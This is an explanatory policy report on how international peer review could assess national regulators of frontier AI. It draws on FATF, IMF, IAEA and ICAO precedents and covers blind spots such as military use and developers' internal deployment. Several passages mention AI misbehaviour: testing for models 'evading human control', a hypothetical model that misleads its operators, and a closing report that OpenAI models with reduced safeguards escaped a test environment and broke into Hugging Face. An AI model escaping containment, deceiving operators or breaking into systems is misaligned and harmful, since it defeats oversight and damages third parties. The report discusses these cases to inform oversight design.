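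Their treatment of incident reporting would be more useful to a reviewer than a tier. They argue that a reporting duty works only if the law specifies who receives the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due and what happens to someone who doesn't send it. Reviewers could turn these four parts into a criterion. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three had both a deadline and a penalty, and two of those were in EU law.

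Neither framework captures how much weight officials and companies give to a rule that isn't binding. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance as an order. A score based on legal force would be too low for that guidance.

The frameworks also differ on whether to count laws below the national level. The World Internet Conference counts state and provincial rules and notes where they apply. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude them unless the evaluator declares otherwise, and Schwab and colleagues list a few separately, such as those of New South Wales. This choice could decide the result for the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, although California has had a statute on frontier models since 2025. Governments would have to settle the question before the first review of the United States, or they would argue about it when the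 draft report arrived.

### A worked example: testing before release

A standard that followed FATF's method would need a criterion for the law and an outcome for results. For dangerous-capability testing, the criterion might be that developers may not release a frontier model in the country until they have tested it for dangerous capabilities and the national authority has had a chance to check. The law would have to provide for five things:

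- a definition of the models it covers, which the authority can update without going back to parliament;
- a duty on developers to test each of these models, and each major update, for listed capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control;
- a power for the authority to obtain the developer's results and the model itself, including a version without safeguards, a set time before release;
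- a power to delay or restrict the release;
- penalties for refusing access or giving false results.

Reviewers would read the statute, the regulations and any formal delegation of powers, and ignore anything not in force by the end of the visit.

| Technical compliance | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|
| Compliant | All five, in force |
| Largely compliant | All five with a minor gap, such as an unclear rule on which updates need a new test |
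| Partially compliant | A binding duty to test, but no power to obtain the model or to delay its release |
| Non-compliant | Only guidance, voluntary agreements or a bill before parliament |

Few governments would do well today. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, only six of them binding. Only two of the six, in EU and South Korean law, put a duty on the company that built the model (their abstract mentions only the EU). The EU would probably be partially compliant, because its law lets developers do the testing themselves and the AI Office's powers are mainly for supervising models already on the market. The US federal government would be non-compliant. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government's testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all voluntary.

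The effectiveness outcome might be that the authority finds dangerous capabilities before the public can use a model, and that its findings change how, when or whether the developer releases it. The host would have to list every model the law covers that was released in the past two years, and state when the authority received each one, who tested it and for how long, what they found, and what the developer changed.

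A record with no dangerous findings would be hard to interpret, because the models could be safe or the tests could be weak. To find out which, reviewers could bring a model they know has a dangerous capability and ask the host's testers to examine it. They could also look for capabilities that the authority missed and outsiders discovered after release.

| Effectiveness | What the reviewers find |
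|---|---|
| High | The authority tested nearly every model in time and found the capability in the reviewers' model; developers fixed serious problems before release |
| Substantial | It tested most models and found the capability, but some results came too late to affect the release |
| Moderate | It tested some important models and relied on developers' results for the rest, or developers released models with serious problems unresolved |
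| Low | It mostly filed developers' reports, missed the capability and never influenced a release |

A country could be rated compliant on its law and low on effectiveness. Suppose it passes a law with all five elements and sets up an authority with nine staff, seven of them lawyers. Over two years, developers release 12 models and send a summary of their tests for each by the deadline. The authority acknowledges every summary but asks for a model only once, and returns it after three days because nobody on the staff can run a biology test. A week after another release, outside researchers get the model to write working attack code, which the developer had said in its summary the model could not do.

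Britain would be closer to the reverse. It would be non-compliant, because companies share their models with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The institute's testers can do work that few others can, but its effectiveness rating might be only moderate, since Anthropic went ahead with two launches despite the weaknesses the testers had found. The legal rating would matter in Britain too, because the institute can easily lose voluntary access, as it did in September.

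### Whether any standard is mature enough

A sceptic could say that this is premature because nobody knows how to measure dangerous capabilities reliably. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus that current tests often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world. Governments haven't agreed on pass marks either. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions on safety testing name the test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure. The Network's best-practice document on automated tests doesn't provide these either. If reviewers wrote today's tests into a standard, governments might get good ratings for running tests that were already outdated for new models.

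The usual reply is that other reviewers also started with unfinished standards. FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990, when its main concern was drug money. It added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and effectiveness scores later. The IAEA was already running IRRS missions when it published GSR Part 1 in 2010, and it revised that document in 2016 to take account of Fukushima. Officials learned what the standards lacked partly by applying them.

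The argument for starting reviews before standards are settled is only partly right. Even an experienced review body may decline to judge what it can't yet define, as the IAEA did with new types of American reactor. Starting early can also do harm. A stricter definition of independence might have stopped the 2007 reviewers from approving Japan's regulator.

The sceptic has a strong case about the tests but a weak one about the regulator. Governments don't need a reliable test for biological weapons skills to agree that an authority should be able to obtain a model, employ people who can examine it, operate independently of the ministry that promotes the industry, and delay a release. Regulators of medicines and nuclear plants have had such powers for decades. Reviewers could also assess the effectiveness outcome without relying on a particular test, by comparing the authority's findings with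 those of other competent testers on the same model.

The members could therefore agree on the requirements for regulators now and put the list of capabilities and tests in an annex that they revise every year. Frequent revision would make it harder to compare a country's ratings over time. With a review every two years, though, governments would learn more from an up-to-date test than from comparable results from an old one.

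## Publishing or withholding the findings

A report on a country's AI oversight would contain judgements on the government, which voters and other governments have good reason to read. It might also contain details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. Existing reviews offer four precedents for deciding who sees what. One of them, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), is the clearest case of complete secrecy, though its members are power companies rather than states.

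| | Who controls the text | Who can stop publication | Share published | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | FATF, once the plenary adopts it | FATF itself, if other members find serious errors | All | Submissions, drafts and discussions |
| Article IV | IMF staff | The country | 96% in 2023 | Market-sensitive facts and unannounced policies |
| IRRS | The IAEA's team | The host | No regular figure | Any report the host withholds |
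| WANO | WANO | Nobody needs to, as WANO does not publish | None | Everything |

### FATF: a public report and private drafts

FATF normally publishes a report within six weeks of the plenary adopting it, though Austria's took about 11. The country under review cannot block publication, or delay it alone. Before publication, members and regional bodies have two weeks to point out errors serious enough to damage FATF's credibility, such as a rating that the analysis doesn't support. If at least two of them, not counting the country itself, raise the same problem, a committee can refer the report to the plenary for correction, and FATF holds it back until the members have settled the matter.

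FATF keeps all material used to produce a report confidential indefinitely, including the government's answers, the drafts and the discussions. Assessors sign a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers officials of the reviewed country, who cannot release a draft with a better rating to embarrass the plenary. Disclosing a document requires the consent of FATF, the country and whoever wrote it.

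MONEYVAL, the European regional body that applies FATF's standards, sensibly exempts documents from the duty of confidentiality if the reviewed country has already made them public (Council of Europe, *Rules of procedure for the 6th round of mutual evaluations*). A government can therefore publish its evidence first and let others check it.

The follow-up is less open than the evaluation. For countries in regular follow-up, FATF publishes its analysis of changes in the law, but not the country's own account of its progress on the key recommended actions. The public can therefore find out that a government has passed a law, but not whether the police now use it.

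### The IMF: publication unless the country objects

The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) calls publication "voluntary but presumed". If a government says nothing by the end of the Board's discussion, the IMF counts this as consent. The government can ask for 14 more days and then for another 14, after which silence again counts as consent. Some countries have opted out of this rule, and the IMF needs their explicit agreement each time before publishing. A government that wants a loan has less choice, because the managing director will generally not recommend the loan to the Board unless the government agrees to publish the staff report.

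When a government refuses to let the IMF publish a report, the IMF posts a notice on its website that the country has not consented, and keeps it there until the report appears. It also publishes the names of members whose consultations are more than 18 months late. Withheld reports should normally become public eventually, because the IMF's archives open Board papers after three years and Board minutes after five.

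IMF staff may not negotiate a report with the government or show it a full draft. Before publication, the government can ask them to delete only two kinds of information, and only if the information isn't already public. The first is highly market-sensitive material, which must be specific enough to create a clear risk of disrupting markets in the near term. The second is operational detail of a planned policy that early disclosure would seriously undermine. Political embarrassment is not a valid reason for a deletion. The Board discusses the full text even if the public version omits parts of it. If the deletions would remove so much that the public version would be misleading, the managing director should recommend against publishing the report.

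By the end of June 2024, the IMF had published 96% of the 112 stand-alone Article IV reports that its Board considered in 2023 (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026, *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy*). Across all the main country reports, including those on loans, the rate was 98%.

Deletions are harder to count. Debt rules require the IMF to remove certain risk assessments from many reports. Excluding those removals, Mandel and colleagues put the share of published reports with deletions at 15%. However, their breakdown gives 2 for advanced economies and 13 for all others, and if these were percentages, the overall share would have to fall between them. They are probably numbers of reports, which would make the share 15 out of 207, or about 7%.

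Staff have also begun approving deletion requests more often. For stand-alone Article IV reports, again excluding compulsory deletions, they approved none of 5 requests in 2021, 14% of 29 in 2022 and 82% of 50 in 2023. Governments may have learned to make better requests, or staff may have become more lenient. In a 2013 review, IMF staff judged that about 5% of deletions did not fully comply with the rules.

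### IRRS and WANO

The IAEA lets the host decide whether to publish, and some hosts are quite open. Latvia's State Environmental Service, which contains the country's radiation regulator, posted the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024) on its website. A host has little need to delete sensitive passages from an IRRS report, because it can exclude sensitive subjects from the mission's scope.

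Power companies founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Its teams, drawn mostly from other operators, spend a few weeks at a nuclear power station and give the results to the company that runs it. WANO does not publish them. A plant manager may well be franker with visiting engineers if journalists and anti-nuclear campaigners won't read their report.

WANO keeps its reviews secret, so outsiders can't judge the reviewers. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO, but the public cannot look up what WANO's teams told it before the 2011 accident. Anyone can read the 2007 IRRS report, which described Japan's regulator as "effectively independent". The report did little to make Japan safer, but publishing it at least let others find this mistake.

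### Does publication make reviewers softer?

One argument for withholding findings is that officials speak more candidly in private. An official might tell a foreign colleague that the minister ignores the regulator's advice, but not if the remark could appear in a newspaper. Governments that expect publication may also show reviewers less or refuse to invite them. But if nobody outside government can read a report, parliament, the press and investors cannot act on it, and reviewers can go easy on a friendly government without anyone noticing.

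The best evidence comes from surveys that IMF staff began in June 2023, which measured only opinion. According to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), 80% of mission chiefs, who lead the country teams, thought the publication rules protected their candour. But 48% of the national authorities that replied thought political sensitivity might have led to less candid reports. The authorities had less reason than the mission chiefs to defend the reports, but only 39% of those surveyed replied.

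Mission chiefs also reported more difficulty with rich countries. Among those working on low-income countries, 74% said the authorities respected the ban on negotiating reports, compared with 55% of those working on advanced economies. This fits the IMF's gentle treatment of its largest members before the 2008 crisis.

The power to refuse publication may reduce candour more than publication does. Of the IMF executive directors who replied, 37% (seven or eight people) thought that a government withholding consent could put pressure on staff to soften their message. A team that wants its report published has a reason to write something the government will accept. FATF's assessors don't have this reason because FATF will publish the report anyway, and publication has not stopped them from criticising rich countries.

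Compulsory publication could still make governments hide more from reviewers. FATF limits this by putting the burden of proof on the country. The IMF keeps what governments tell it in confidence out of the report. Officials may also worry less about eventual publication than supporters of secrecy assume. In the same surveys, 85% of authorities and 58% of directors thought opening the IMF's archives earlier would not affect candour.

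None of this compares the same reviewers working with and without publication, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Sorting the findings of an AI review

Some findings from a review of AI oversight would be much more sensitive than others, so a single publication rule for the whole report would either reveal too much or withhold too much.

| Kind of finding | Example | Who should see it, and when |
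|---|---|---|
| Legal gap | No authority can delay a model's release | The public, at once |
| Staffing and budget | The institute has no biology testers | The public, at once |
| Dependence on companies | A developer can end the institute's access at any time | The public, at once; contract details later or not at all |
| Dangerous capability of one model | A released model can write working attack code | The judgement on the authority at once; the model and capability after a delay; the method to reviewers only |
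| Security weakness | The institute stores a model on a poorly protected network | Reviewers only, until the host has fixed it |

Laws are public, so a developer's lawyers will know about a legal gap before the reviewers do. A House of Commons committee has already published a list of gaps in Britain's laws.

Findings about staffing need slightly more care, because in a team of three a finding about skills could identify a person. Publishing total staff numbers and missing specialisms would normally be enough. Such findings can be public, as an example from the nuclear field shows. When an IRRS team reviewed the IAEA's own radiation safety regulator, it recommended checking whether the regulator had enough people and money, and advised the IAEA to consider formalising the regulator's independence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

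A government and a developer might both want to keep quiet about a regulator's dependence on companies. The developer could argue that its access agreement is commercially confidential, and parts of it may be, such as prices or technical details of how testers connect to the model. But reviewers can publish whether the company can withdraw access without notice, since this concerns public oversight and can be reported without quoting the contract.

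Reviewers should publish some parts of a finding about a particular model sooner than others. Suppose they find that an authority approved a model without noticing that it could break into hospital computer systems. They could immediately publish that the authority missed a serious capability, and why, but they should give the developer time to fix the model before naming it. The delay can be short for hacking skills, because models that anyone can download gain similar skills within months. A finding about biological weapons might need to stay secret for much longer, because a software update cannot protect people from a pathogen. Reviewers should probably never publish the exact test questions, because people could use them as instructions and developers could train models to pass them.

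The case for secrecy is strongest for findings about security weaknesses. Even other reviewers should receive only what they need to check that the weaknesses have been fixed, because some of them work for governments whose intelligence services would like a copy of a leading model.

Most of the findings that can be published immediately are ones that would embarrass a government, such as legal gaps, staff shortages and dependence on companies. A government that asked to keep its whole report secret for security reasons would therefore mainly be hiding these weaknesses.

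### Three compromises

One option is a public summary with a confidential annex. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear safeguards, sending a detailed annual implementation report to member states and publishing a shorter statement, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank. However, a host could press for anything awkward to go into the annex. Reviewers could prevent this by writing the summary themselves, including every rating and recommendation, and using the annex only for evidence. Even then, a summary can make a finding easy to miss without omitting it, as the summary of the 2007 report on Japan did with its finding on inspectors' access.

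Another option is to publish the full report by default and delete passages only for stated reasons, as the IMF does. This makes findings harder to remove. The danger for AI is that governments could use "national security" to justify far more deletions than market sensitivity does at the IMF. The White House cited security when it asked in September that models be kept from British testers, and a government could give the same reason for deleting a paragraph about that request. Deletions would have to be limited to details that would help someone steal, attack or misuse a system. Officials from two countries uninvolved in the review should decide what to delete, and the published text should mark each gap and give the reason. The other members would read everything except the details of unrepaired security weaknesses.

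The third compromise is to keep deleted passages secret for a limited time. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. A review body could likewise publish each deleted passage when the host reports on its progress a year later, unless the reviewers agreed that it was still dangerous. A government could then delay an embarrassing finding but not remove it. The delay might still be enough for a minister who expected to have changed jobs by then. A finding about one model could be out of date after a year, but a finding that nobody had the power to stop a release would still matter.

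The last two work best together, with a small annex for test methods and unrepaired security weaknesses. Some governments would refuse to take part on those terms, possibly including those with the most advanced developers. The review body could offer them the IMF's arrangement, in which a government may withhold the report but the public learns that the report exists and who withheld it. Reviewers would then face pressure to soften their findings, as some IMF directors described, but members of parliament would at least know which report to request.

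## What could give a poor report consequences

Japan faced no penalty abroad for keeping its limits on nuclear inspectors, whereas a country on FATF's grey list may lose business with foreign banks. AI has no equivalent of those banks. If governments wanted a poor review of AI oversight to have consequences, they would have to find someone able to impose a penalty, and the most detailed plan for this relies on trade.

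### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could reliably enforce them. National authorities would regulate the companies, though a government without its own testers could ask the IAIO to monitor firms. The plan does not cover military AI.

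Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require regulators to license large data centres, the companies that train frontier models, and each model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Their example threshold is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk.

A country whose AI rules were too weak for certification could lose access to members' markets. Members would bar imports of any goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to that country.

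A further rule would require members to write these trade bars into national law to keep their own certificates. Penalties under international agreements are often weak because a government that imposes them faces higher prices or retaliation while every member shares the benefit, so each government would rather leave the job to others. Suppose that country A loses its certificate and country B keeps buying A's software. B would then have broken a condition of its own certificate and could lose access to every other member's market, so it would do better to enforce the bar than to ignore it. Governments that wanted to spare A would face the collective-action problem instead, because they would have to join together to change the rules.

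The rule works only if the other members are willing to decertify B. That is easy if B is small, but if B is the United States, they face the original problem again. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start, though they report that a similar requirement has worked in parts of shipping regulation.

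Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin, and the trade bars could then draw in the rest. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life or national security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues think the bars would probably be allowed if they followed agreed international standards and reduced the risks. That defence would be weaker if only three or four governments had written the standards.

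### What has happened since 2023

No government has set up an IAIO. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes international proposals for governing AI through computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI asks states only to explore creating an institution. The plan assumed that the leading AI states were starting to regulate, but in January 2025 the United States revoked the executive order that had required developers of large models to report to the government.

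The export half of the plan exists in a different form. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again a year later. These controls depend on how powerful the chip is and who is buying it, so the Chinese government could not expect to get them lifted by improving its AI regulator. The controls also don't enable the United States to check how buyers use the chips or to detect chips that reach China through a third country.

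Other proposals come closer to inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes building an International AI Agency in phases. The agency would begin by testing frontier models, develop the network of AI safety institutes, and eventually trial audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

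### How aviation does it

The closest working precedent is in civil aviation, where an international body examines the regulators and national governments decide on the consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, says it had audited 187 of its 193 member states by January 2025. It audits the authority that oversees a state's airlines and airports, not the airlines themselves. Auditors ask standard questions about laws and staff, and about whether the authority carries out inspections and gets problems fixed. The state's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. The average was 67.71% at the end of 2024, and states scored worst on resolving safety problems, according to ICAO (2025).

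If a state lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk, ICAO records a "significant safety concern" and informs every member. If the concern isn't resolved, ICAO publishes it as a red flag on its website. States can still put off an audit, and ICAO postponed ten safety activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024. An advisory group recommended escalating such cases to a formal demand for information and then, if necessary, a safety concern. ICAO has since covered this in its manual.

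The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts airlines from countries whose aviation authorities do not meet ICAO's standards. It assesses the authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or operate flights that American airlines sell under their own codes. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a country that fails the assessment (Category 2) can continue their existing flights under closer supervision. They cannot expand those flights or start serving the United States unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline.

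ICAO's findings help the FAA decide which countries to reassess, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). As soon as the FAA notifies a country of a reassessment, it now freezes that country's services at current levels and stops accepting its safety approvals under any mutual recognition agreement, without waiting for the result.

The FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA cites this as evidence that the programme works. The programme probably has helped, but the FAA began removing inactive countries from the list in 2013, so the 90% may exclude some countries that had problems but no flights.

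### Thailand's downgrade

On 18 June 2015, ICAO gave Thailand a red flag after an audit with 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). The FAA moved the country to Category 2 later that year. It cited problems including a shortage of technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

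Thailand responded quickly. On 1 October 2015 it split up the department that had both regulated aviation and run airports, and made the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) an autonomous regulator. Japan's nuclear regulator lacked this kind of separation before Fukushima. CAAT hired and trained inspectors and made every international airline apply again for its certificate. The consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator helped CAAT from April 2016, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017).

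ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, although 463 findings were still open. Thailand's score had risen from 34.20% to 41.46%, and reached 65.07% about a year and a half later. But the FAA restored Category 1 only on 22 April 2025, after a reassessment that began in November 2024 and produced 36 more findings, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The American penalty can't explain all of the reform, because the red flag came first. The penalty also blocked flights that Thai airlines might have added, which is easier for a government to accept than losing existing flights.

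Penalties of this kind fall on companies that may have done nothing wrong. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, the head of the country's airline chamber told Skift (2023) that the downgrade had cost Mexican airlines more than $1 billion. Delta's president said the problem was with the regulator and that Delta had no concerns about the safety of its partner Aeroméxico, according to Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected*. An AI developer could likewise lose sales because its government had not hired enough testers.

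### Who could cut off the United States or China?

The FAA has leverage because foreign airlines want to fly to the United States. In frontier AI, the United States is mainly the supplier, and the governments that might want to penalise it are customers. A country that barred products made with American AI would have to give up much of the software its companies use. British testers' 17-day loss of access to new American models suggests that Washington can also retaliate. Even grey-listing harms rich countries less than poorer ones.

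China is in a different position, because the United States has already restricted its access to chips. Those restrictions can't serve as a threat unless good behaviour would end them. Chip restrictions may also become less effective. Ansari warns that they depend on chips being made in only a few places, which may not last.

ICAO has had trouble with a large state too. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* reports that after Western sanctions, Russia put about 450 foreign-leased aircraft on its own register while most were still registered in Bermuda. The aviation treaty does not allow an aircraft two valid registrations. ICAO red-flagged Russia in September 2022, and the flag was still there three years later. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) called it politically motivated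 and objected that ICAO had not made a separate visit. Russia asked Bermuda to remove the aircraft from its register, but AVweb thinks this was because China had banned planes with two registrations. Access to a market Russia still needed may have mattered more than the flag.

Import bans would also be harder to apply to AI than to airlines. Airport officials know where an aircraft comes from, but a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to write an accounting program. A company could also download a model from an uncertified country and run it on its own computers.

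Certification could still influence countries that want American chips or European customers, and it might stop developers from moving to a country with lax rules. But it would do little about the models American and Chinese companies build at home, which pose most of the danger from frontier AI.

### Milder levers

Mutual recognition of tests is the most promising alternative. If Britain and the EU accepted each other's results, a developer whose model had passed in London would not have to repeat the test in Brussels. If the British testers then received a poor review, the EU could go back to doing its own tests. The developer would lose some time, and the penalty would end when the British testing improved. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission already combines mutual recognition with peer review. The bodies that certify products under its standards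 review one another, and countries may not demand duplicate tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending to AI the international networks through which countries recognise each other's accredited certifiers and laboratories. The drawback is that few governments require tests, so being spared a second one is worth little for now.

When buying AI systems, governments could also ask for more evidence of safety if the developer's home regulator had a poor review. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that in other industries certification matters only when market and policy conditions give it force, and large public contracts could supply some of that force. But a health service that depends on one American model may not be able to refuse it.

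The EU has the most leverage over American companies because it can set conditions for selling to its large market. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all domestic AI regulation binds foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there, so a company could keep its most capable model out of Europe and still use it internally in California. The EU also judges the company's own conduct, so a review of the American regulator would mainly help it decide which companies to examine first.

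Insurers and investors are the nearest equivalent to the banks that respond to the grey list. An insurer might charge a developer more if nobody outside the company had checked its models. But insurers can question a developer directly, so they would learn less from a report on its regulator than from the company's own record.

### Whether penalties cost too much freedom

Trager and colleagues argue that their plan protects sovereignty because each government would choose how to meet the standards. The plan would also protect secrets well, since foreign officials would not need to enter a leading developer's premises. But members would lose some control over their trade policy, and a country that depended on exports would have little real choice about its AI rules.

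| | Who examines AI developers | Who decides on the penalty | What members must do to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection, on the nuclear model | Foreign inspectors | The UN Security Council, if the inspectorate reports a breach | Carry out any sanctions the Council orders |
| Aviation model | The national authority | Each government, for its own market | Nothing |
| Certification with compulsory trade bars | The national authority, or the IAIO if asked | The IAIO, by withdrawing the certificate | Bar imports, and possibly chip exports |

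Whether certification or inspection would restrict a country's freedom more depends on the country. A state with leading developers may object most to inspectors who could learn the developers' secrets. A state with no frontier developer has little for inspectors to see, but under certification it could lose customers and chips if foreign assessors thought its regulator was understaffed. Certification with compulsory trade bars would therefore restrict most countries more than inspection would. The current US administration would probably reject both.

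Penalties would also make reviews less honest. A government that could lose its export markets would have reason to hide weaknesses and bargain over ratings, as may already happen at FATF.

Aviation avoids some of this by keeping the audit separate from the penalty. An ICAO spokesman said that red flags inform other countries and are not a punishment, and that each state decides how to use them, according to Airways. An AI review could publish its ratings and let each government decide, under its own law, whether to retest models from the reviewed country, so each would keep control of its trade policy. Enforcement would be uneven, because governments would be stricter with rivals than with allies or suppliers they depend on, and the free-rider problem would return. That is probably worth accepting in the first few rounds, since few governments would invite reviewers whose report could automatically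 close their export markets.

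## What a review of national rules does not see

A peer review covers only what the reviewers examine, however serious the consequences of a poor report. Reviewers of a national regime mainly examine the regulator, so they miss areas that the law puts outside its remit. The regulator has no records of those areas to show the reviewers, who have no reason to mark it down for something that isn't its job.

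The IRRS team that reviewed Japan in 2007 made no finding about the nuclear regulator's lack of power to order safety upgrades at existing plants. An AI review could make a similar mistake by asking the host for a list of models released in the past two years and checking how well the authority had tested each one. The list would omit models that a developer used only inside the company or built for an intelligence agency, so the authority could get the top rating without knowing that those models existed.

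### Military and intelligence use

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both leave out military AI. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Its parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

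Proposals for international oversight usually exclude military AI too. Trager and colleagues limited their certification plan to civilian AI for practical reasons. They expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, which do most frontier development. They thought arms control for military AI was desirable but would be slow, and that governments could try out methods on civilian AI before applying them to their armed forces. The World Internet Conference also left military settings out of its index of 24 countries, though it calls them an important part of AI safety governance.

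Leaving defence out of peer reviews is sensible, since few governments would join a review that let foreign officials into their defence ministries. Nuclear inspection has similar limits. A state without nuclear weapons can take material out of IAEA safeguards to fuel a submarine, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers offer the agency a list of civil facilities it may inspect.

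But the line between civil and military use is easier to draw for reactors than for AI. A submarine's reactor and a power station are different machines in different places, so a regulator can tell them apart. Safeguards inspectors also look for shortfalls in the civil stock of plutonium, which would occur if a government diverted some to military use. A government can copy an AI model onto a military network without removing the original, so the civil regulator has no shortfall to detect.

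The same general-purpose model can serve civilian and military users at once. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered its staff a government version of Google's Gemini, which the public also uses. A few months later the department got into a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was over contract terms, and no AI regulator had a say in what the military could do with a model that civilians also use.

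It isn't clear how a review should classify such a model. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except AI built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, which would make a commercial model civilian even after an army bought it. They also write that the distinction depends on how the technology is used, which would make the army's copy military. The AI Act's exemption for AI used "exclusively" for military purposes is more useful. A model that its developer also sells to the public stays within the Act, so the EU's AI Office could test the model but not a defence ministry's use of it.

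A review of national rules would miss much of how a state's military uses AI. A defence ministry may run a version of a public model without the usual safeguards and connect it to intelligence data, and tests of the public version would reveal little about how the military version behaves. The ministry may also not share what it learns with civil regulators who need to know it. For example, if military testers found that a model sometimes misled its operators, the regulator responsible for the same model in hospitals might never hear about it.

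### Models at work inside the company

Developers often use their models themselves before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic has described growing use of Claude Opus 4.6 by its own staff during the last stages of training. Some of the delay is good practice, because a company needs time to test a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but its engineers can use the model in their work during that time. A company that expects a model to speed up its own research may prefer never to sell it, so that rivals don't get the same help.

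The version of a model that a company uses internally is often riskier than the one it releases. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies use versions that comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. No customers complain about these models and no outside researchers test them, so a regulator knows only what the company tells it. The models may also change constantly, without numbered releases, so a test done in March might reveal little about the model in use in May. Oversight starts earlier in other industries. American nuclear inspectors work on site at power stations, and drug companies must give the regulator detailed plans before they test a medicine on people.

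In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether any duty applies before release. The AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including most internal use. But the Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. If a developer's engineers used an unreleased model to maintain the company's billing software, it would be hard to call that scientific research. The company would have a much better case for the exemption if the model designed experiments for training its successor. Researchers worry most about this second kind of internal use, because models that help build better models could improve faster than people can check them. Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides and concludes that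 the question is still open.

SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, more clearly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed | Yes, explicitly |
| Main uncertainty | Where exempt research ends and "own use" begins | What counts as using a model "extensively", which triggers some duties |
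| What the authority regularly receives | A detailed report once a model is on the market; before that, mainly the developer's general safety framework | A summary every quarter of the risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days |
| Can the authority check for itself? | Yes, the Commission can demand access to models | No |

The EU has strong powers, but they may not cover companies' internal use of AI. California's rules do cover internal use, but the state has no way to check what companies report. Its whistleblower protections partly make up for this, because an employee can report what a company's quarterly summary leaves out. California's definition of a critical safety incident also mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that broke into another company's computers might not qualify.

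New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but it applies only within the state. A bill in the US Congress would let the federal government demand a developer's code and model, but the government could act only against systems released outside the company. Officials would also need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need information to justify oversight but can get that information only through oversight.

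### The agents that left their test environments

This gap was theoretical until the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One of the models was already public, but OpenAI's later technical report identified an internal research model as the main driver of the breach.

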